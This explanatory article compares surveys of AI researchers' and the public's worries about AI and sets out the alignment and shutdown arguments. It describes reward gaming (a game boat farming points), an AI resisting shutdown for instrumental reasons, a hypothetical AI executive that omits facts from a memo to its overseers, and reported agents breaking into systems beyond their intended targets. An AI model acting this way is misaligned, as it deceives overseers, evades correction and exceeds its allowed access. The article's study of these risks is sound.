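The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It drew 3,718 answers, which the team sorted by hand after finding that sorting software didn't help. The table shows ten of the roughly fifty categories.

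| Worry | Share of answers | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Criminals or others using AI to do harm |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labour |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
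| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm |
| Deskilling | 2.3% | Loss of skills and critical thinking |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning |

No single worry dominates, and the most common one appears in only about one answer in nine. More researchers worried that the public misunderstands AI, or that people exaggerate what it can do, than worried about existential risk. One complained that people see AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie" instead of knowing roughly how it works, as they might with a washing machine. Another said the problem was not rogue AI like HAL 9000 or Skynet, the murderous computers of "2001" and "Terminator". Some members of the public cite the same films as a reason for worry.

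Karanam, who did most of the sorting, found that about the same share of respondents in universities and industry worried about existential risk. Worries differed more between people with different beliefs about the technology. About half the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 5% of that group worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were less likely to worry about hype (2%, compared with 10% of the others).

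### Why neighbouring categories cannot simply be added

Between 4.0% and 7.4% of researchers worry about alignment and control (4.0%), existential risk (3.4%), or both. The exact share is unclear because the team could put a single answer into as many as three categories. For example, a researcher who wrote that an uncontrollable AI might kill everyone could count towards both. The combined share is 4.0% if everyone in the smaller category was also in the larger one, and 7.4% if nobody was in both.

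The published shares add up to about 137%, so answers often fell into more than one category. In the one combined figure that O'Donovan and colleagues give, nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. The separate shares for those four categories add up to 26.8% because they count some answers more than once.

The categories also overlap. The team defines misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, but its example is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malice. Karanam notes that few respondents explained what kind of misuse they meant or who would be responsible. They could have meant a doctor trusting a chatbot's wrong diagnosis or a terrorist asking it about viruses.

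Worries about losing control are also spread across several categories. Besides the two obvious ones, the team had separate categories for advanced AI (2.0%), lack of human oversight (1.9%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment. All six add up to 13.9%, which is the most generous possible estimate and includes answers as vague as "I think the most interesting one is AGI." The often-quoted 3% is a fair estimate for existential risk in particular, but too low for the share of people whose main worry was related to controlling AI.

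### When researchers have to give a probability

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest, but it produced the 5% median that Kestin and Soares compared their Harvard audience to. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers given that October by 2,778 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. Everyone estimated the probability that machines better than people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction given as the example. Each person also answered one of three more specific questions, chosen at random.

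| Outcome | Gave it at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|
| The long-run effect is extremely bad, such as human extinction | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment within 100 years | 41% |
| AI causes this at any time | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes this | 51% |

The bottom row, which comes closest to a takeover, has the highest figure. But extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The four-point gap may be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

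The same survey included a list of 11 worrying scenarios, and the researchers' answers to it look much more like those to the London question. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%). A powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe came seventh in the published chart, and AI systems with the wrong goals gaining power and reducing people's role in decisions came tenth.

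Grace and colleagues also asked which of 11 traits at least some of the most advanced AI systems would have by 2043. Researchers rated "take actions to attain power" least likely, and it was the only trait with a median rating below an even chance. A takeover requires something like this trait, though a loss of control does not.

The next round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the analysis covers 1,580 researchers. On the general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median estimate doubled from 5% to 10%, and the average was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník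 velkých AI laboratoří* reports that 1,489 people answered.

The rise in the median may reflect a real change in researchers' views, because AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from one survey to the next. But the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, so the two rounds may also have reached somewhat different people. The median also doesn't show how deeply researchers disagree. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* discusses a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, in which a quarter of estimates were 1% or lower and another quarter were 25% or higher.

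In this round, too, researchers worried most about false information, with 83% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Portfolio gives 46% for the scenario about a powerful AI with the wrong goals and 43% for the one about AI causing a catastrophe. So the apparent conflict with the London survey also appears in AI Impacts' own results. The researchers gave a median 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, yet concern about deepfakes was more widespread.

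### The dispute over which survey to believe

O'Donovan and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask researchers for probabilities, because doing so treats them as if they had special access to the future, hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are, and prevents them from describing risks in their own terms. A weather forecaster can base a 30% chance of rain on thousands of similar days, but there are no past AI takeovers on which to base an estimate. O'Donovan and colleagues also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

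Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, defended them in *FAQ* (October 2025). She agrees that the estimates are rough and that nobody should act on the exact numbers. But she argues that they are still informative, because people had often claimed that nobody working in AI worried about existential risk, and the surveys showed otherwise. She adds that governments can't avoid guessing about the future, since a decision to leave AI alone also relies on a guess about how dangerous it will be.

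Her most convincing evidence is against the possibility that people worried about extinction pushed up the results by being much keener to respond. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey. Most importantly, researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5% in 2023, so enthusiasts for the subject can't account for that figure.

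Grace also considers the London survey weaker than her own because its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for hers in 2023, and because it excluded 20% of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues write that they kept only surveys from people who had ticked a consent box, which may explain the exclusions. Grace also complained that they had not explained clearly how they chose whom to invite. Their 2026 paper partly answers this by giving the subject areas and dates they used. The low response rate is still a problem because people with strong feelings about hype, for instance, may have been more willing to spend time on an unpaid survey about AI.

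Grace concedes that researchers' predictions can change a great deal with the wording. According to Portfolio, respondents in December 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so it's hard to see why automating every occupation should take 56 years longer. Researchers' estimates of extinction risk may be no more consistent.

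Small probabilities are particularly hard to express. Grace discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a good point about the median, but the experiment is still a reason not to treat 10% as a measurement.

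It is also unclear what respondents imagined. "Similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" could mean that AI systems rule over people or that a dictator uses AI to rule over everyone permanently. Grace acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability, and says that AI researchers often seem more concerned about other outcomes. A newspaper that reports the median as a 10% risk of extinction therefore overstates what respondents said.

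The two teams mostly disagree about what a survey of researchers is for. Grace's surveys are better evidence that many researchers take an extreme outcome seriously, while O'Donovan and colleagues' open question better shows which worry researchers would raise first. A researcher can take an extreme outcome seriously and still have a different main worry.

### People who specialise in AI's risks

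In a recent study, specialists in AI's dangers did not put rogue machines first. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 international experts in late 2025. Nearly all of them had worked on AI risk, so they don't represent AI researchers in general. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

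When the experts chose the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most over the next five years, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power and 22.1% disinformation and influence. The loss of a shared sense of reality tied for fourth place, at 21.6%, with AI that has dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or copying itself.

The last of these five is the closest to a takeover, but it covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and accidents. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% if nobody introduced new safeguards. They rated AI misalignment separately, at about 17%, falling to 9% if governments and companies took practical precautions.

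These percentages are not comparable with AI Impacts' figures for extinction, because Saeri and colleagues counted financial losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, as well as more than a million deaths. A cyberattack that shut down banks for a week could qualify without killing anybody. The experts also didn't rank their concerns by severity alone. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among their top concerns but only 20th for severity.

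### Comparing researchers with the public

The difference between researchers and the public shrinks when both groups answer the same kind of question. O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Both groups' top three choices were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. In fourth place, the public chose worse customer service and the researchers chose less contact between people. Unlike the public sample, the researchers came from all over the world, but those based in Britain didn't differ much from the rest.

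Misinformation came first among the listed worries for both the ordinary Americans in the Clearer Thinking study and the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Both groups placed powerful AI with harmful aims well below it.

The Pew Research Center survey of June 2025 is the closest match to the London survey among those with open questions. Pew put its open question only to the 57% of American adults who had rated AI's risks to society as high, so the right-hand column below gives its figures as minimum shares of all adults.

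| Worry in people's own words | Researchers, 2024 | Adults who rated the risks as high, 2025 | All adults, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk (researchers) or AI taking over (adults) | 3.4% | 9% | 5% |
| Control of AI more generally | 4.0% | 8% | 5% |
| Malicious use or crime | 10.6% | 11% | 6% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | 6% | 3% |
| Job loss | 7.1% | 9% | 5% |
| Lost skills, laziness or thinking less | 2.3% | 22% | 13% |

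In the first row, the public's figure is two to six percentage points higher than the researchers', depending on the column. The real gap may be smaller, since some of the adults counted in that row may not have meant a takeover. A lecturer who expects the audience to be preoccupied with a takeover and colleagues with something else would be wrong about both groups.

The gap in the last row is much larger. Adults mentioned people becoming lazy, dependent or less able to think far more often than researchers mentioned deskilling. Even adding the researchers who worried about overuse and uncritical use brings their total to at most 8.6%. Timing may explain some of the difference, since by June 2025 people had had another year to see pupils and colleagues use chatbots to write for them. Pew had also asked about human abilities earlier in its survey, which may have prompted some of these answers.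 But the difference is very large, and these explanations may not account for all of it.

Direct questions don't show clearly whether the public or researchers worry more about extinction. In the Politico poll of September 2026, reported by The Blaze, 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Among researchers, 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment. The public seems more worried only if "moderate" means roughly 10%, and the poll came 21 months after the researchers answered.

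Two surveys from 2023 suggest the opposite. In April, Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% of American adults thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. In October, 41% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. But the researchers' figure would tend to be higher because they were asked about a longer period and a broader outcome, and because many people would call something "moderately likely" only if its chance were well above 10%.

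Agree-or-disagree questions avoid the problem of converting words into percentages. In a 2022 survey cited by Grace and colleagues, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation. This 25-point gap is the best sign that the public is more alarmed, but the statements were different and attention to AI had grown considerably between the surveys. Settling the matter would require asking both groups the same question about extinction in the same month.

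Researchers and the public differ much more clearly over AI's benefits. In the London survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI couldn't improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. In Pew's 2025 comparison, as reported by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. O'Donovan and colleagues add that both of Pew's groups wanted more regulation.

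Researchers can be hopeful about AI and still fear it, however. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao and others of 2,352 AI scientists, 40.9% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the public. A researcher may therefore sound more cheerful than the public because she expects AI to help cure diseases, even if she is just as worried about what could go wrong.

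### What the 2024 answers could not take into account

Both large surveys of AI researchers date from 2024, so they don't reflect events of 2026 such as the Hugging Face break-in and the warning Jacob Coxon gave when he resigned from Anthropic. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

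The surveys also tend to miss people like Coxon and Hubinger. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself warns that its sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws names. Staff at these companies may be more worried than other researchers because they see the newest systems first, or because people who already took the danger seriously chose to work there.

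A small survey from 1 to 9 October 2026 offers a first look at opinion since those events. The technology site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to research on AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% considered malicious use the main danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose effects on society such as the concentration of power and economic upheaval, and fewer chose alignment problems. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher.

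Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 63.7% of the researchers thought it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Malicious use led effects on society by only about ten of the 103 respondents, a gap that could easily be chance. But alignment problems ranked below both, so unless the sample was badly skewed, most researchers still didn't consider them the main danger, even after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

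## What AI researchers ask when they hear the takeover argument

The most common question on the cards at Questacon was "Will robots take over the world?", whereas AI researchers who hear the takeover argument tend to ask how a takeover would happen. They want to know why anyone would give a machine such a goal, and why its makers wouldn't notice the fault and fix it. Some of this difference comes from the setting. Questacon's visitors wrote down whatever occurred to them, while the researchers were responding to an argument they had just heard. Members of the public who had heard the same argument might also ask whether the machine could be switched off.

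The fullest record of researchers' questions comes from Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University. ChatGPT came out that November, so the interviews are now mainly a historical record. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The other five came from outside recommendations, and Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, notes that they had given alignment an unusual amount of thought.

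Few of the people Gates emailed agreed to talk, so the random selection doesn't make the 92 representative. In *Re: "Targeted Outreach to Experienced Researchers"*, Gates recalls that the response rate was usually under 5% and that the sample leaned towards "friendly, sociable people". Gates also argued back during the interviews. The transcripts are therefore a good source of objections and replies, but a poor measure of what researchers believed beforehand.

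### The alignment argument and the shutdown argument

Gates put two arguments to the researchers. One, the alignment argument, is that very capable AI systems won't pursue quite the goal their designers intended, and that this mismatch is dangerous. In a talk at Stanford, *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*, Gates (2022) illustrates the argument with a boat in a video game. The designers wanted the boat to win races but trained it by rewarding points. It learned to circle in one corner of the course, collecting bonus items over and over, because that earned more points than racing.

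The argument from the boat to a danger has three steps. First, designers have to turn what they want into something a machine can pursue, such as a score. Second, the score leaves out things people care about, because human values are hard to write down and differ between people, cultures and periods. Third, the more capable the system is, the more ways it can find to raise the score at the expense of what the designers left out.

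The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* includes a more mathematical version. If a system controls n variables but its score depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a program that plans lorry routes might control punctuality, fuel use and the drivers' rest. If its score counts only punctuality and fuel, then n is 3 and k is 2. Every minute of rest it cuts lets a lorry arrive a little sooner, and the score includes no penalty for lost rest, so the program cuts rest to zero.

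According to the shutdown argument, highly intelligent systems will also have an incentive to make sure "that they are not shut off or limited in pursuing their goals". This is an instrumental incentive, meaning a reason to seek something because it helps with almost any goal. Gates quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a robot that has to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot that has a goal, can plan, and knows that somebody might switch it off has this incentive even if it doesn't fear death. By the same reasoning, it also has an incentive to acquire money or computing power.

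In the interviews, Gates described an imaginary AI chief executive whose plans keep failing because people shut it down. It also needs their approval, and they want a one-page memo, so it writes one that leaves out some of the facts.

The arguments are more worrying when combined. Engineers usually deal with a faulty machine by switching it off, correcting it and trying again. But a capable system with a faulty goal would have a reason to stop people from correcting it, so Gates warns that people might get only one chance to set the goal properly. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the same link more cautiously, writing that agents with problematic objectives would "plausibly" have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans.

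Many interviewees told Gates they were frustrated by the public's fear of a plot like "The Terminator". Some seem to have assumed that anyone worried about a takeover was thinking of the film. Grace (2017) had already wondered whether machine-learning researchers who complained of misunderstandings were criticising people like her or those who "put pictures of Terminator on everything".

At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 interviewees called the alignment argument valid and 58 called it invalid. For the shutdown argument, the counts were 55 and 51. At least 18 people gave both answers about alignment, and at least 15 did about shutdown. Some may have changed their minds, while others may have accepted one part of an argument and rejected another. Gates made such partial agreement more likely by ending both arguments with the claim that "this is dangerous". When Gates put the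 shutdown argument to the Stanford audience, one person replied, "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger."

### Why would anyone design the goal that way?

Many researchers objected that nobody would build such a system. The boat's designers made a mistake that anyone watching the screen could see, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would presumably choose its system's goals more carefully. This objection has become stronger since 2022, because people can now tell a chatbot what they want in ordinary English, and it usually interprets the request correctly without a list of every exception.

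AI safety researchers reply that nobody has to design the dangerous behavior. The makers of the coffee robot never told it to protect itself, but it does so because it can't fetch the coffee if it is shut down. Some interviewees suggested not telling the system that it could be shut down. Gates answered that a system able to operate in the real world would probably work that out.

Safety researchers also doubt that training reliably produces the goal the designers intended. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told the Clearer Thinking podcast, "You don't get what you train for." His host compared training to evolution, which made people like tasty food because that helped them survive. People now manufacture so much tasty food that it makes them ill. A model trained to be helpful might acquire some other goal that went along with helpfulness during training. Its command of English wouldn't solve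 this problem, because a model could understand what people want without having the goal of providing it, as a con artist does with his victims.

The comparison with evolution is imperfect, however, because developers can test a model and train it again if they dislike what they find, and evolution has no equivalent step. So the strength of Soares's reply depends on how much developers can learn from the tests.

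### Won't testing, oversight or ordinary engineering fix it?

Many researchers expect the problem to be manageable, much as safety is in aviation. Aircraft makers test their designs, investigators study accidents, and flying gets safer even though no aircraft is perfect. AI companies also have a commercial reason to make products that follow instructions. Some of Gates's interviewees expected developers to solve alignment as part of their normal work, and others thought perfect alignment unnecessary. Many relied on human supervisors, on AI systems that would check other AI systems, or on someone physically stopping the machine.

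Safety researchers reply that a test shows only how a system behaves during the test. The people supervising the AI chief executive approve its plans based on its memo, without knowing what the memo leaves out. Gates said he would be "very excited" to see good human oversight, but warned that a system that reasons better than its supervisors could deceive them. It might also copy itself onto the internet before anyone could shut it down. Commercial pressure will lead companies to fix the faults that customers complain about, but customers can't complain about a fault that appears only once a system has become very powerful.

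Beth Barnes, who tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told 80,000 Hours that models were not very good at reasoning except "out loud in English", so people could largely read what they were thinking. This gave supervisors an advantage that the memo example leaves out. It would be as if the AI chief executive had to leave its rough notes beside the memo. But Barnes thought this might not last as models improved.

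Much of the disagreement is about whether smaller failures will come before serious ones. If they do, and they are visible, engineers can learn from them, as they do from near misses in aviation. But engineers may find a fault too late if the system behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction. Experience with ordinary software can't settle the question, because ordinary software doesn't act to hide its faults.

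Specialists disagree about how convincing the case is. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, no longer found the central argument of Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* very compelling. But in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he still ranked AI safety as a high priority, so a researcher can reject a well-known version of the argument and still take the danger seriously.

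### Aren't people the larger danger?

In *Interviews*, at least 17 of the 97 interviewees considered misuse a bigger problem than misaligned AI, and 11 thought AI less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Gates did not ask everyone about these views, so more may hold them. Russia invaded Ukraine during the weeks of the interviews, which probably made nuclear war seem a more pressing danger than hypothetical AI.

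Someone who raises this objection can still believe that AI could be powerful. They don't have to explain how a machine might come to want power, because people already want power over one another. In Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher, feared a permanent dictatorship like North Korea's. He thought that incompetence had saved people from such governments in the past, and that "AI is going to just make control easier." He sometimes wondered why AI safety people didn't talk more about runaway governments.

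Some interviewees said that people have alignment problems too. Employees ignore instructions and politicians break promises, they argued, yet societies still function. Gates replied that most individuals have much less power than a very advanced AI might have, and that people resemble one another in biology and upbringing far more than an AI would resemble them. Gates added that people can at least shape an AI's goals while building it.

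A researcher can worry about both dangers. Duvenaud also feared that machines might make themselves more powerful, and compared humanity to monkeys, whose future now depends on humans, a slightly cleverer primate. But reducing one danger can increase the other, because a perfectly aligned AI would also be more useful to a dictator. Anyone who worries mainly about misuse therefore has good reason to ask whose intentions the AI would serve.

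### Controllable tools or uncontrollable agents

Severin Field turned objections from Gates's interviews into a survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Only about ten were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited through a Cambridge fellowship that also supported Field's work.

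Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the five that Field used to describe two opposing views of AI.

| Statement | Agreed, all | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
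| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the top three statements tended to agree with the other two, and Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". The bottom two statements belong to the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". Someone who thinks of AI as a very good calculator will find the shutdown argument bizarre, since a calculator has no preference about being turned off. The argument is much easier to follow for someone who pictures an employee with plans of their own.

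Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. On average, safety researchers were only slightly more inclined than the others to expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, but they were far more doubtful that people could always turn AI off. Many of the others seem to accept that AI would have an incentive to preserve itself but trust that people could still turn it off.

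The survey also asked how well respondents knew AI safety terms. A third had at most heard of the AI alignment problem. For scalable oversight, methods for supervising systems more capable than people, the share was 58%, and for instrumental convergence, the idea behind the shutdown argument, it was 63%. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well. (Field's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it.) But specialists often don't know the terms of neighbouring specialities. In the same survey, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a statistical tool used in machine learning.

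Respondents who knew the safety terms were less confident that people can control AI. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The link could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers in the sample, who were both worried and familiar with the research, would strengthen the link too.

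Two other findings suggest that unfamiliarity is only a partial explanation. Field had respondents read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or technology, and their views barely changed. In Gates's interviews, 30 people who had never heard of AI alignment called the alignment argument valid. But a conversation may change views more than a short text does. About five months after the interviews, 42 of the 82 interviewees who answered a follow-up email reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 had taken some new action at work.

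### Where is the evidence in present systems?

In 2022 safety researchers had no good answer to this question. The boat showed that a machine could pursue the wrong goal, but it never resisted being switched off. Gates conceded that instrumental incentives were not arising in the systems of the time, and suggested that those systems did not reason well enough. Some interviewees said they would need to see examples in current systems before considering work on the problem. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports that researchers preferred more technical and less philosophical texts, and a text by Carlsmith came last. This suggests that they care more about technical evidence than philosophical argument.

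Other interviewees thought it was too early to look for evidence. They argued that nobody can predict how a system will fail before knowing roughly how people will build it. Gates had some sympathy with this, since a researcher who worried about alignment in the 1950s could hardly have made much progress without knowing about deep learning, the method behind today's AI. If advanced AI were 300 years away, it would make sense to wait.

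Waiting is harder to defend now than in 2022, when 22% of Gates's interviewees thought that humanity would never build AI with general, human-like abilities, most often because they couldn't see how current progress would lead to it. By late 2025, interviewers were asking about a much later stage, in which AI systems could automate AI research itself and each generation would help build a better one. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews on this subject with 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies. Because these researchers weren't a random sample, the change of subject doesn't show how far the average researcher's views have shifted.

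In summer 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems, giving researchers some of the present-day evidence they had asked for. The agents attacked targets their operators had not meant them to touch, which supports the alignment argument. Because this happened during tests, it also weakens the assurance that testing will catch a problem before it does harm.

The incidents are weaker evidence for the shutdown argument. According to that argument, capable systems will look for intermediate steps that help them complete their tasks, and an agent that breaks into a computer for this reason has found one. But the tests were about hacking, so an attack on the wrong target is less surprising than it would be from an agent assigned to do accounting. A break-in also doesn't show that an agent would resist being switched off, or that it sought access for anything beyond the task.

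The incidents also fell far short of a takeover, since people found out what the agents had done and stopped them. Researchers who trust the off switch and safety researchers who don't can therefore both cite these incidents. More telling evidence would be an agent on an ordinary job that, without being told to, hid from its operators or blocked their attempts to shut it down.

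## The problems of explaining risk to the public, and how researchers answer

Someone who asks a researcher whether AI will take over usually wants an answer within a minute or two, and a short answer can go wrong in several ways. The listener may picture a machine that hates people, or stop taking the subject seriously once "Terminator" comes up. The researcher may move from terrorists to runaway software without separating the two risks. If she works for an AI company, the listener may suspect her of trying to attract business. Researchers answer in very different ways, and an answer that avoids one of these problems often makes another worse.

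### Malice, consciousness and badly chosen goals

According to the alignment argument, a machine can be dangerous because its goal is slightly wrong, but listeners often take this to mean that the machine will turn evil. The teacher who told Stephen Hawking about "The Terminator Conversation" in 2015 was trying to correct that impression. In the exchange that Tegmark reproduced, the teacher said that software has no motives or sentience and only optimises, ruthlessly, a function that people wrote. The teacher therefore thought the real danger was that AI, like any complicated code, can behave unpredictably in unusual cases.

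Hawking agreed with the teacher that malice was not the danger, but he thought the danger was far greater than that of a bug. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, he said, and people would be in trouble if its goals differed from their own. He compared such an AI to someone who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant, without having anything against ants. A student who took "no malice" to mean "no danger" would have missed how Hawking's view differed from the teacher's.

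This is hard to explain without words that suggest a mind. In the same session, a biologist pointed out that living things compete for resources because they evolved to, and asked what an AI would be "interested" in doing. Hawking accepted that a designed machine need not have an animal's goals, but added that a very intelligent one would probably develop "a drive to survive". He meant that staying operational would help it achieve its other goals, but a listener could easily think he was attributing an animal instinct to it after all.

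In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public lecture at Princeton in March 2025, Narayanan and Mitchell discussed whether speakers could avoid human-like language when describing AI. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, said he and his co-author had tried to keep it out of their book on AI but gave up because avoiding it was more trouble than it was worth.

Questions about consciousness cause similar confusion. At a 2016 Carnegie Council event in New York, *Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know*, an audience member, George Holevas, asked the speaker, Jerry Kaplan, whether machines could become sentient. Kaplan, an entrepreneur who taught at Stanford, called this "fundamentally a religious question". But a takeover doesn't depend on the answer, because an AI can have an instrumental incentive to gain power without having feelings.

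### When a film gets in the way

At the same event, Don Simmons asked whether a machine could yet do something harmful that people couldn't control, as in "2001: A Space Odyssey". When Kaplan checked that he meant HAL 9000, the film's murderous computer, Simmons said it was just an illustration and repeated that he was asking about control. Kaplan then went through the plot and called its premise laughable, because HAL's engineers could have built in a rule against killing people. Most of his answer was about the film, but Simmons needed to know whether engineers can make such a rule work reliably.

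Films can also lead people who explain AI risk to spend their time on denials. In March 2021 the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from "Terminator 2" on a podcast and asked Kelsey Piper, who writes about AI risk, whether it was "for real". Piper replied that AI risk doesn't look much like "Terminator". She thought such films had damaged work on the problem, since anyone who pictures robots with guns and a time traveller will find the idea ridiculous. She may well be right, but she rejected the film's version of the risk before she explained her own view.

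The film gives people who reject the warnings an easy target. In September 2026 Steve Eisman, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, told CNBC that "this whole Terminator thing is garbage". According to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, he said this because he believed AI companies were manufacturing a crisis to obtain regulation that would protect them from competitors. Companies could be doing that even if AI systems were about to escape human control, but dismissing the film made him seem to have rebutted the warnings as well.

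### One word for two dangers

"AI risk" can mean that people will use AI to do harm, or that AI will do harm by itself. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he explained his fears in an interview for CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*. He said people already connect ChatGPT to their light bulbs, and asked viewers to imagine that the AI refuses to turn on the light. CBS News reported that he then said people could misuse AI to develop biological weapons, but his own words were "It's doing God knows what, and producing stuff that could kill everyone."

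An AI that refuses to turn on a light is acting by itself, while misuse requires a person who intends harm. In Coxon's sentence about the weapon, "it" seems to be the AI, but a reader can't tell whether he feared terrorists using a chatbot or an AI making a virus for its own purposes. The two dangers call for different precautions. CBS News mentions that Anthropic had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Blocking customers may stop a terrorist, but it wouldn't stop an AI system that had escaped its makers' control.

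Interviewers also switch between the two dangers. In NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026), Ayesha Rascoe asked Thomas Dekeyser, who has written a history of resistance to machines, about Coxon's warning and models that had broken out of tests. Soon afterwards she asked whether there was enough protection from "bad actors". Both are good questions, but a casual listener might have thought they were about the same danger.

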